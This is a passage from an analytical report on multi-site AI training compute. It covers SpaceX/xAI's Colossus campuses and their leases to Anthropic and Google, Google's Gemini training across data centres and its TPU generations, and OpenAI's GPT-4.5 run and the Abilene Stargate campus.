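xAI began its second site in Memphis in 2025. SpaceX says the first cluster there came online in 91 days, a month faster than at Colossus 1. Musk had announced a first batch of 550,000 GPUs, also for training, and in late December 2025 he announced the purchase of a third building that would bring the company's training capacity to almost 2 gigawatts.

Sources name the campuses differently. Bloomberg counts three, Colossus 1, 2 and 3. The prospectus names only two and uses "COLOSSUS II" for data centres in both Memphis and Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, so that name probably covers the third campus too.

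Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 hold different mixes of chips. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports that Colossus 1 held over 220,000 GPUs in May 2026. About 30,000 were GB200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the rest were H100s and H200s, from the older Hopper generation. It puts Colossus 2 at more than 550,000 GPUs, all of them GB200s or the later GB300s.

That second number is a little suspicious because it matches Musk's original target, and the power supply suggests a lower one. According to the prospectus, the two Colossus sites together provided about 1 gigawatt of computing power. Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 megawatts, which leaves about 700 for Colossus 2. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so 700 megawatts could run nearly 400,000 chips. The calculations below use 400,000.

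xAI had wanted to use all of these chips together. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, a Bloomberg report from 12 June, describes a plan to train the most advanced Grok models on the three campuses as one cluster. It relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and SpaceX did not respond to its questions. According to these people, engineers ran into latency problems when they connected Colossus 1 to the other two sites, which are more than 10 miles away. Ageing network equipment and the mixture of chip generations made matters worse. SpaceX then decided that Colossus 1 would be worth more to other companies than to its own teams.

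The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* makes the same claim more firmly, saying that SpaceX "could not make the facility work for its own AI models". It cites no new source, so it shouldn't count as confirmation. The statement is also wrong if taken literally, because xAI had already trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 there.

### Could 10 miles really be the problem?

At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a signal takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles (16 kilometres), or 160 for a round trip. A real fibre route might be twice as long as the straight line, but even then the round trip would take 320 microseconds, less than a hundredth of 1% of a five-second training step. Meta has pretrained across buildings with similar delays, and Nvidia lost only 4% of its training speed over a distance about 60 times as long. The signal's travel time alone is therefore very unlikely to have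 made the plan fail. This is an inference from physics and other companies' results, since SpaceX has not published measurements of the link.

Bad software could turn the small delay into a large one. Suppose 1,000 participants pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, and the software waits for an acknowledgement over the long link before sending each new piece. It would wait about 2,000 times per exchange, totalling 0.32 seconds, or 6% of a five-second step. Engineers can avoid nearly all of this delay by first summing the gradients within each site.

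The distance could also have caused trouble indirectly by overloading the switches' memory. RDMA networks on Ethernet are designed to avoid losing any data. When a switch is close to overflowing, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving while the signal travels to the sender and the data already on the fibre drains. On a 16-kilometre link, a port running at 800 gigabits per second receives another 16 megabytes in that time. A switch with 64 such ports could need about a gigabyte of memory to hold it all, while switches designed for use inside a building typically have between 100 and 200 megabytes. Engineers may well describe the resulting stalls as a latency problem. Newer equipment or better traffic control can fix them, which would fit the complaint about an ageing network.

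A lack of bandwidth seems at least as likely an explanation. SpaceX expects its next models to have multiple trillions of parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient for a 3-trillion-parameter model is 48 terabits, and an all-reduce among three sites requires each to send 4/3 of that, or 64 terabits. To keep the exchange within 5% of the step time, each site would have to send 64 terabits per second for 20-second steps, or 256 for 5-second steps. At 10 terabits per second, the exchange would take 6.4 seconds, longer than an entire 5-second step. Ludlow's explanation that old or low-bandwidth links can create delays suggests that "latency" in the report may simply mean any kind of waiting.

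### How slower chips hold back faster ones

The complaint about mixed chips is the most convincing of the three. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. If both get the same amount of work in a synchronous job, a GB200 that finishes in 4 seconds has to wait another 6 seconds for the H100 to finish.

With about 190,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s, Colossus 1 has the computing power of some 265,000 H100s. Colossus 2, with 400,000 Blackwell chips, has that of about a million. Ignoring all network delays, the choices would look like this:

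| Arrangement | Speed, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 alone | 1,000,000 |
| Both sites, with the same work for every chip | 620,000 |
| Both sites, with work matched to each chip's speed | 1,265,000 |

Adding Colossus 1 in the simplest way would have made training 38% slower than leaving it out. Data parallelism allows slower chips to take smaller shares of each batch, but this would have made training at most about a quarter faster, before any losses on the link. It would also have required more engineering. An H100 has less than half the memory of a GB200 and sits in a server of 8 chips instead of a rack of 72, so the engineers would have had to split the model differently at each site, tune two versions of the software and keep the sites finishing at the same time.

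The shortage of engineers may have been as serious as the shortage of bandwidth. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported in *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) that xAI's pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five by mid-May 2026. It also reported that the mixed hardware at Colossus 1 had made Grok difficult to train there, and that xAI had moved the work to Colossus 2 and left many chips idle. Huxiu published this five days before Bloomberg, which gives Bloomberg's account some support, though both may rely on the same sources.

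The mix of chip generations may not have been a mistake, since xAI bought the best chips available at each stage and opened the site in 122 days. Any company that expands over two or three years will end up with several generations, and the older chips may be of little use for its largest jobs even when they share a network with the newest. An observer who counts every chip in a region will therefore tend to overestimate the largest training run they could support.

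### The leases

Anthropic was the first tenant. On 6 May 2026 it announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Later that month it expanded into Colossus 2, according to a post by its co-founder Tom Brown, reported by Verdict. The contracts cover about 325,000 GPUs in total, which implies about 105,000 at Colossus 2. Google and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models, signed contracts in June.

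| Tenant | Capacity | Monthly rent | Contract runs until | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 325,000 GPUs | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | $5.27 |
| Google | about 110,000 GPUs | $920 million, from October 2026 | June 2029 | $11.46 |
| Reflection AI | GB300 chips at Colossus 2 | $150 million, from July 2026 | end of 2029, if it pays the full $6.3 billion | unknown |

The Anthropic terms come from the prospectus and the Google terms from Huxiu's June article. For Reflection, Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026) gives the price and start date, and Wccftech gives the location. The hourly rents in the last column are the monthly rents divided by the number of GPUs and by 730 hours. At Anthropic's and Google's rates, Reflection's $150 million would pay for about 18,000 to 39,000 GPUs. Because Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Google's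 chips are presumably at the newer sites, which would help explain their higher price.

These contracts are less firm than their headline totals suggest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the value of the Anthropic agreement at nearly $45 billion over three years. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so less than $7.5 billion is guaranteed. Musk has called the agreement a 180-day lease, which is consistent with these terms. Google's contract has a similar clause that takes effect at the end of 2026. Musk has said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing becomes very scarce.

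Anthropic and Google both said they needed the chips to serve customers, which means inference. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that the deal would let Anthropic raise usage limits for its products, and ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, describes service errors it encountered while Anthropic was short of capacity. Google called its lease a short-term bridge to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents. Reflection, which has to train the models it releases, is the tenant most likely to use its chips for pretraining.

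Anthropic could still train on Colossus 1, since it has sole use of the site, including the network fabric, and a company has little reason to tell competitors how it divides its computing. But the site is now best suited to inference. A group of H100s can serve some users while a rack of GB200s serves others, and a slow link to another campus does no harm. The chips that would have held back a training run across three campuses are still just as useful to a company that is short of capacity for its users.

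### The "coherent gigawatt-scale" cluster

While SpaceX was signing these leases, it was telling investors that it had been the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". This claim can be reconciled with Bloomberg's account of campuses that could not work together, mainly because the prospectus defines its terms very loosely.

The prospectus's glossary defines an AI training cluster as a system for "training and running" advanced models, which includes inference. "Gigawatt-scale" covers facilities designed to use about a gigawatt or more, whether or not they do so yet. The glossary doesn't define "coherent". Elsewhere, the prospectus describes coherence as tight integration of hardware and software, lists benefits for both training and inference, and applies the word to future satellites linked by lasers. None of these passages specifies a bandwidth, a delay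 or how many chips must work on one job.

The prospectus describes the data centres of Colossus II as "part of" the coherent cluster, but its entry for Colossus 1 does not. If the cluster includes both, it had about a gigawatt, but according to Bloomberg the link between its parts did not work well enough for training. If it includes only Colossus II, it may well have been able to run one large job, but by the estimate above only about 700 megawatts were in operation. In that case, the claim could still be true of the design. Either way, the claim does not show that anyone had run a synchronous job on a gigawatt of chips, and by June the leases had made such a job impossible without the tenants' chips or new ones.

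A prospectus is usually more reliable than a post by Musk, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But that risk also gives lawyers good reason to choose definitions that are hard to prove false. Specific statements in the prospectus, such as the one that Grok-5 was in training at Colossus II, are more useful. Willison (2026) quotes the same statement from the first version of the filing, dated 20 May.

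### Why SpaceX rented out its clusters

Technical trouble best explains why SpaceX gave up all of Colossus 1, and did so first. The site was the hardest to combine with the others and would have added little to a training run at Colossus 2. But this cannot explain why SpaceX also rented out GB300s at Colossus 2, which were among its newest chips and were at the site it had chosen for Grok-5, so the failed link was probably not the main reason for the rentals.

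The high rents explain much more. In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated the size of the rental market using the 2025 median price of $3.33 per GPU-hour. Anthropic pays about 60% more than that for a package of mostly old chips, and Google pays more than three times that price, although their rents also cover processors, storage and networking. An October investor analysis in Huxiu's *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026) estimated that rented capacity pays back its cost in less than a year. At such prices, a company might rent out chips even if it could have used them well itself.

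The share offering probably influenced the timing of the deals. SpaceX published its prospectus two weeks after the first Anthropic announcement and signed with Google a week before the planned offering, in which it hoped to raise $75 billion. Its AI business had taken in $818 million in the first quarter and lost $2.5 billion, while the Anthropic contract alone was worth $3.75 billion per quarter. But SpaceX kept renting out capacity after the offering. Bavto (2026) reports that in the first weeks of the third quarter it contracted another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue over six months. By October, according to Huxiu's analysis, it had five tenants paying at a rate of about $54.5 billion a year. That is twice the rate of the two contracts announced before the offering.

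The evidence on demand for Grok is mixed. Downloads fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web, and the share of users who pay was a fifth of ChatGPT's. But the prospectus reports 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March, up from 89 million in December. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by November, but Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" compared with revenue. So people were using Grok, but SpaceX was earning too little from them. Huxiu expected Grok to bring in about $8 billion a year by the end of 2026, less than a sixth of the rental income.

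Weak demand is also a poor explanation for the lease of Colossus 1, because xAI had used that site for training and bought much of its inference elsewhere. The loss of most of its pretraining team is a better explanation, because a company with a handful of people in pretraining cannot make full use of several hundred thousand chips.

The evidence suggests that SpaceX had chips at Colossus 1 that it could not easily use, found that competitors would pay a great deal for them, and then found that they would also pay a great deal for chips it could use. The first discovery depended on Anthropic's shortage in the spring of 2026, which nobody could have predicted from a floor plan in 2024.

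### The position in late 2026

Renting has since become one of SpaceX's largest businesses. In the second quarter it accounted for most of the growth in AI revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and one unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking revenue from Starlink, the satellite internet service. The AI figure includes income from the leases, Grok and the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has bought.

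Musk does not seem entirely happy with the result. In November he reportedly renamed a chat group of the company's AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he warned that renting out computing might be more profitable than developing new AI, and that he had told engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. SpaceX now gives up rent on every chip it uses to train Grok.

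Now that the company rents out computing capacity, a huge cluster on one fabric in its next buildings would be much weaker evidence of plans to train Grok than it was in 2024. xAI had no rental business then, so such a cluster was hard to explain without a plan to train. SpaceX now expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on construction and equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, and Huxiu's analysis considers what it would earn from renting out another 10 gigawatts in 2027. A tenant may also want a single fabric, either for its own training or for flexibility.

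Grok's training has moved to the newer campuses. In June, SpaceX named Colossus 2 as the training site for Grok-5, and its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said around that time that the company had not given up on its own AI services. Even on the lower estimate of 400,000 chips at Colossus 2, the three tenants named above would leave SpaceX around 150,000 Blackwell chips, which together have more computing power than all of Colossus 1. The newer tenants may have taken some of these, and new construction has probably added more. SpaceX could therefore still pretrain a model larger than Grok 4, if it has enough engineers and is willing to forgo the rent.

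## Google's Gemini training across several data centres

Google has trained single models across several data centres since at least 2023, which SpaceX could not do with its campuses around Memphis, according to Bloomberg's sources. Google's technical reports describe how it did this, making Gemini, its main family of models, the best-documented case of synchronous pretraining on more than one site. The reports give some detail on chips, software and failures, but they leave out what an outside observer would most like to check: the number of chips, the locations and the speed of the links.

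### How the first Gemini models used several data centres

Google trains on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it installs in groups called pods. In the generation used for Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, a pod held 4,096 chips. Google engineers Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. Each chip links directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces are connected, known as a 3D torus. The grid is built from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, each of which fits in one rack. Electrical cables join the chips inside a cube, and 96 optical links run from its faces to switches that steer light with tiny moving mirrors. If a cube fails, the switches can connect a spare in its place.

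Each chip in a pod could send 2.4 terabits per second to its neighbours, so Google kept the most demanding traffic inside pods. According to Google's report on the first models, *Gemini* (2023), engineers split Ultra across chips within a pod and used data parallelism between pods, some of which were in different data centres. With this arrangement, the sites only had to exchange gradients.

*Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of small open models, gives an example of the same scheme. Google trained the model with roughly 7 billion parameters on 16 pods of 256 chips each. Each copy of the model occupied 16 chips, so each pod held 16 copies and the whole run had 256. The pods combined their results over the data-centre network. If the copies in a pod first sum their gradients over the pod's own links, the pod has to send out only one gradient, of about 14 gigabytes, instead of 16 gradients.

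A single program controlled the whole Gemini run through a Google system called Pathways. The compiler scheduled data exchanges in advance so that they overlapped with computing as much as possible. Google DeepMind has developed methods that exchange gradients less often, but *Gemini* describes ordinary synchronous training. It calls Google's network delays and bandwidths "sufficient" for this but gives no figures for either.

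Failures were common because the run used so many chips. Google kept several copies of the model's state in the chips' memory, so after a failure the run could recover from a healthy copy instead of reading a saved one from storage. This helped raise the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85% to 97%. Silent data corruption was harder to detect, because a faulty chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Google expected such corruption to affect the run every week or two. In synchronous training, the wrong number enters the combined gradient and reaches every copy of the model at every site.

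It is unclear how far apart the data centres were. "Multiple datacenters" could mean neighbouring buildings on one campus. But the report's citations for the network between clusters include a 2018 paper on the private network that joins Google's data centres around the world. This citation suggests that some of the links were longer.

### What Google disclosed about later models

*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a Google paper on medical versions of the models, reports that Google also trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on pods in several data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gave the next detailed account, and Google published much less after that.

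| Model | Chips | Chips per pod | Several data centres? | Number of pods, locations and link speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | TPU v4 | 4,096 | yes | not given |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | TPU v4 | 4,096 | yes | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | TPU v5p | 8,960 | yes | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | "TPUs" | not given | not given | not given |

Hardware failures interrupted Gemini 2.5's training run several times an hour. Google's software handled them by dropping the affected "slice", a group of chips within a pod, and continuing with the rest. This kept each delay to tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

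The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, and about half of the remaining 6.6% went to these reconfigurations. That is roughly two minutes in every hour, or four interruptions if each took 30 seconds. At ten minutes each, four interruptions would have taken 40 minutes of every hour.

Google also improved its defences against silent corruption. When a step produced suspicious numbers, the software immediately repeated it and compared intermediate results from each chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed faulty hardware. So faulty hardware corrupted around one step in 6,700, which would add up over a long run.

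The 93% for Gemini 2.5 and the 97% for the first Gemini models are not quite comparable, although Jouppi and colleagues present them as similar measures. The 97% counts only useful new steps. About 4.5% of the computed steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were replays or rollbacks for debugging, so its share would be about 89% by the earlier definition.

Neither figure shows how much the distance between sites slowed training. *Gemini 2.5* attributes all of the lost time to failures and none to waiting for gradients. Either the gradient exchange overlapped almost completely with computing, or Google counted short waits within a step as computing time. Nvidia's smaller test between Chicago and Virginia is more informative on this point because it included a single-site comparison.

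The size of the run can be guessed from the report's statement that training continued at about 97% of full speed while one slice was out of action. If the missing 3% was that slice's share of the work, there were about 33 slices. Jouppi and colleagues describe slices of about 2,000 chips as popular, and four of those fit in a pod with some cubes to spare. With slices of that size, the run would have used about 68,000 chips in eight or nine pods, with the computing power of some 32,000 H100s, a third of the first Colossus cluster. This is a rough guess, since a different slice size would change it proportionally and part of the lost speed may have had other causes.

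Google almost completely stopped disclosing such details with the next generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists TPUs as the hardware and JAX and Pathways as the software, and adds only that training "can be distributed" over many devices. Google told the journalist Marin (2025), in *Google challenges Nvidia*, that it had trained the model entirely on TPUs and was serving it only on TPUs at the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, refers readers to the previous version's card for hardware details.

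Google may still train its models across several sites, and the engineers' 2026 paper suggests it can do so over long distances. The paper describes training "across multiple supercomputers in multiple regions", and in Google's cloud business a region is a separate geographical area. But the paper's source is the Gemini 2.5 report, which mentions only multiple data centres. The engineers may know more than that report disclosed, or they may have used "regions" loosely.

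### The campuses in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio

Patel and colleagues, writing from outside Google, produced the best-known account of where this training could happen. In 2024 they identified two areas where Google was building several large campuses close together.

The first area is on the border of Iowa and Nebraska. Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles from one another, and Lincoln is about 50 miles away. The analysts put the older part of Council Bluffs at close to 300 megawatts and Papillion at more than 250, and expected all four campuses to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. The second area is around Columbus, Ohio, where they expected three campuses to reach 1 gigawatt in total by the end of 2025.

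Network delay would hardly matter within either area, or even between the two. They are roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, so a round trip would take about 11 milliseconds, or 0.2% of a five-second training step. Patel and colleagues thought Google could connect the two areas to train a single model, though they described its software at the time as working across campuses within one region.

The existence of the campuses and the distances between them are the most certain parts of this account, because anyone can check them. The power capacities are the analysts' estimates, drawn from a database of more than 5,000 data centres, and the totals for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts. The contents of the buildings are the least certain. The analysts wrote that they "believe" one building at Council Bluffs holds a vast number of TPUs, and they acknowledged that much of the campus is used for conventional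 work. They also stated that New Albany, near Columbus, housed three generations of TPUs, but did not explain how they knew.

Nothing in the account links a particular Gemini model to a particular campus. The layout of the data centres fits what Google says about its training, but a company with no plan to train across sites might also group them this way to save on staff and fibre.

### A network for a million chips

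In April 2026 Google announced a new generation of TPUs and a new data-centre network called Virgo. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that training now needs more power and space than a single data centre can offer. Google had been working around that limit for years, but here it cited it as a reason for a new network design.

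The design has three layers. Links between chips connect up to 9,600 of the new training chips into a pod. Virgo then joins 134,000 chips, or 14 pods, into one fabric within a data centre. Traffic between sites travels over Jupiter, Google's general-purpose network, which also connects the chips to storage and ordinary servers.

Even the largest training runs would send a manageable amount of traffic over a shared network. If eight sites trained a trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps and allowed 5% of each step for exchanging data, the ring method would require each site to send 28 terabits in a quarter of a second, or 112 terabits per second. Virgo can carry about 400 times as much, 47 petabits per second, between the two halves of a single site. A model ten times as large would need ten times the capacity between sites, which is still a small fraction of the capacity used between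 chips within a site.

Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that this arrangement can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. At 134,000 chips per fabric, that takes at least eight data centres. They say the same network can connect up to 80,000 Nvidia GPUs in one data centre and up to 960,000 across sites.

These statements describe what the system could do, and were published before the new chips were available to customers. Google has not reported a training run on a million chips, and it does not define "training cluster", just as SpaceX did not define "coherent". The announcement also doesn't give the capacity of the links between sites. The Gemini 2.5 report covers a much smaller system, but it is better evidence because it describes a training run that took place.

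### Training chips and inference chips

Google's eighth generation of TPUs came in two versions, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company had foreseen growing demand for inference several years earlier and concluded that training and inference would benefit from specialised chips. This split could give observers a new signal, because GPUs can do either kind of work, whereas a company that orders 100,000 training chips seems to be planning to train models.

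The specifications in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* allow a rough check of how specialised the chips are.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Google's description of its focus | pretraining and other training | sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
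| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Fast memory on the chip | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Network within the pod | 3D torus | Boardfly |

Training is usually limited by arithmetic, and TPU 8i has 80% of the arithmetic speed of TPU 8t. Generating text is usually limited by how fast a chip can read the model from memory, and TPU 8t reads memory at 76% of the speed of TPU 8i. Using the wrong chip would therefore reduce speed by about a fifth to a quarter, and probably by more once the networks are included. TPU 8i's Boardfly network reduces the number of hops between chips, which helps when a user is waiting for an answer, but a TPU 8i pod has only 1,152 chips, compared with 9,600 for TPU 8t.

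A penalty of that size matters a great deal to a company spending billions of dollars, so an order for TPU 8t is good evidence that the buyer expects to do a lot of training. It is weaker evidence of how the chips will be used two years later. An owner short of capacity for users would rather serve them at three quarters of the speed than leave chips idle, and Vahdat notes that both chips can run various workloads.

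"Training" also covers much more than large pretraining runs. TPU 8t includes SparseCores, units that Google originally developed for the recommendation models behind advertising, search ranking and YouTube. According to Jouppi and colleagues, transformers, the type of model Gemini is, made up 74% of Google's internal work on its training TPUs in 2026. The rest of the work was not on transformers, and many of the transformers were presumably small. Vahdat and Lohmeyer present TPU 8i as a chip for both inference and reinforcement learning, so an order for "inference" chips may be part of a plan to train a model.

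Google's earlier chips show how unreliable the labels "training" and "inference" can be. Jouppi and colleagues count Ironwood, the generation before TPU 8t, among Google's training machines. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a turn towards inference. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Ironwood competes with Nvidia for inference work, but also that Anthropic, which committed to over a million TPUs, uses them mainly for training. Google used TPU v5e, which the survey calls cost-optimised, to train the Gemma models and some of the first Gemini models.

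By November 2026 the new labels had become a less clear guide to whether a chip was for training or inference. Google Cloud's *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026) describes a system called TPU 8tx, which combines the training chip's silicon with the Boardfly network and AMD processors. Google offers it for inference and fine-tuning on confidential data in regulated industries. Someone who knew only how many TPU 8t dies Google had ordered would count the dies in these systems as training capacity.

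An order for training chips is a much clearer sign of pretraining plans when an AI developer buys them for its own use than when Google buys them, because Google may be planning to rent or sell them. Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*), and some of them install the chips in their own data centres.

The type of chip is a better guide than the layout of a site to whether the owner expects to train models there. It indicates little about the size of the largest job, because the same 100,000 chips could run one huge pretraining job or hundreds of small ones. The network is more useful for judging size. Finding 100,000 TPU 8t chips on one Virgo fabric would be stronger evidence of plans for a huge job than the chips or the network alone, since Vahdat says that Google derived the network's bandwidth from the needs of trillion-parameter training.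 Outsiders seldom learn which chips a building contains, though they can photograph it years before it opens.

### Links that are older than the models

Google's fast private network between data centres is almost no evidence of plans for large-scale AI pretraining. The company built it to copy search indexes, stored files and videos between sites, long before it trained Gemini. Patel and colleagues mention Spanner, a Google database that supports YouTube and Gmail and can spread its data across the globe. Such services would have required fast links even if Google had never trained a large language model, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

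A large increase in capacity on one route would be more informative. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was upgrading the sites around Council Bluffs with high-bandwidth fibre. This fits a plan to train across them, but Google's growing cloud business could also explain it. Training also shares the Jupiter network with storage, so an outsider who could measure the total traffic would still have to work out which part was gradients. The same upgrade would have been much stronger evidence at a company like xAI, which had no video service or large cloud business to explain it.

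Observers who looked only for one giant site would have made a worse mistake. Google said it trained its first Gemini models at "unprecedented scale", but no single building or campus had to be large enough to hold all of Ultra's chips. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected some of the campuses planned for OpenAI and Microsoft to be larger than any Google campus, but considered Google ahead in training across several campuses. Much of that lead was in software for scheduling exchanges and coping with failures, which satellite images can't show.

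Adding up the chips at all of Google's campuses leads to the opposite error, overestimating the size of a training run. Many of those chips serve Gemini to users, rank search results or run cloud customers' workloads, and in 2026 Google was short enough of capacity to rent GPUs from SpaceX. The total is at best an upper limit on the size of run Google could attempt. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Google had already installed millions of TPUs, so if the guess of about 68,000 chips for Gemini 2.5 is roughly right, that run used only a small part of the total.

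## OpenAI: GPT-4.5's multi-site run and the Abilene campus

OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once, an approach Google has also used. But OpenAI owned almost no chips and had to fit the run into clusters that Microsoft could supply. Around the time of the run, construction began in Abilene, Texas, on a campus with roughly ten times the computing power the run needed. OpenAI has said less than Google about how it trained across sites but more about why, and its remarks help explain what it wanted from the new campus.

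### A run too big for one cluster

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presents it as the result of scaled-up pretraining and says of the training hardware only that the company used Microsoft's "supercomputers", in the plural. At the launch, researchers said they had pretrained it in multiple data centres at the same time. VentureBeat took this to suggest a decentralised method like that of the start-up Nous Research, but the remark fits ordinary synchronous training over fast links just as well.

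Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained in a recorded discussion with the training team why OpenAI split the run across several sites. OpenAI wanted a tenfold increase in computing over GPT-4, and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster", according to the transcript excerpts in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. OpenAI would presumably have used a single cluster if Microsoft had had one large enough.

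The split added to the engineering work. Preparations began about two years before the run, which used tens of thousands of GPUs, according to ZenML's summary of the discussion. The software used to train GPT-4 had to be changed for the new run, including how it managed the run's state. Hardware faults that had been rare became frequent. One bug was easy to dismiss because it crashed the job only once every hundred or thousand steps, but the team kept looking until it found the cause. Early on, the run was so slow that it was projected to take another two years, but fixing a few problems sped it up considerably.

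Tootoonchian said the run was at the limit of what OpenAI's system could handle. For the next tenfold increase in scale, he most wanted better fault tolerance, including a network that would work around its own failures without involving the training software.

OpenAI has not said how far apart the data centres were. To estimate the run's cost, Epoch AI assumes it used the equivalent of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, for 90 to 165 days from about May 2024. If that is right, the "multiple data centres" may have been mostly neighbouring buildings joined by very short links. More distant sites may also have taken part without being included in the estimate.

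Fortune (2025) reported no clear leap in GPT-4.5's performance across the board, and Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) pointed to the rising cost and diminishing returns of larger pretraining runs. Observers therefore began to ask whether the huge clusters then under construction were still meant for such runs.

### Eight buildings in Abilene

The largest of those clusters was in Abilene, the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Construction began in June 2024. In March 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced that the full campus would have eight buildings with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts and would be finished in mid-2026.

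According to the announcement, each building could operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" on one fabric. Crusoe must have meant 50,000 GPUs, because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, and 50,000 racks at 130 kilowatts each would draw an impossible 6.5 gigawatts. That many GPUs would fill about 700 racks and draw about 90 megawatts, close to the 103 megawatts per building in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Eight such buildings would hold 400,000 GPUs.

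Epoch AI follows the site through satellite images, permit filings and company statements.

| Date | Buildings in operation | Power for computing | H100 equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite images |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | permit filing, satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | estimate from the state of the buildings |
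| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

The last row is the least certain. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumes that the final stages of those two took as long as they had for an earlier building. It is therefore safe to say that three quarters of the campus is in use, and likely that all of it is. The 824 megawatts cover only the computing equipment, whereas the 1.2 gigawatts also cover cooling and electrical losses.

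### One fabric per building, or one for the campus?

In March 2025, Crusoe announced that each building would have a single network fabric. By September, Converge Digest was describing a single fabric connecting hundreds of thousands of GPUs across all eight buildings. That would raise the largest possible synchronous job from 50,000 GPUs to 400,000.

Oracle supports the larger claim. In October, Oracle (2025) named the network Zettascale10 and said it connects GPUs in multiple data centres into one cluster. Oracle said the data centres are within a two-kilometre radius to give the lowest delay for "large scale AI training workloads". In the same announcement, an OpenAI vice president confirmed that the companies had developed the network and deployed it first at Abilene. Oracle was taking orders for the product at the time, and the announcement does not give the bandwidth between buildings.

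The two-kilometre radius is not itself a sign of pretraining, because the gradient exchange would work almost as well over 100 kilometres. Keeping the buildings close does help with pipeline parallelism and lets the builder use cheaper optics.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, May 2026) gives a more detailed account of the engineering. Its authors, who include Tootoonchian, work at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies. The paper describes a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) and a network layout designed around it.

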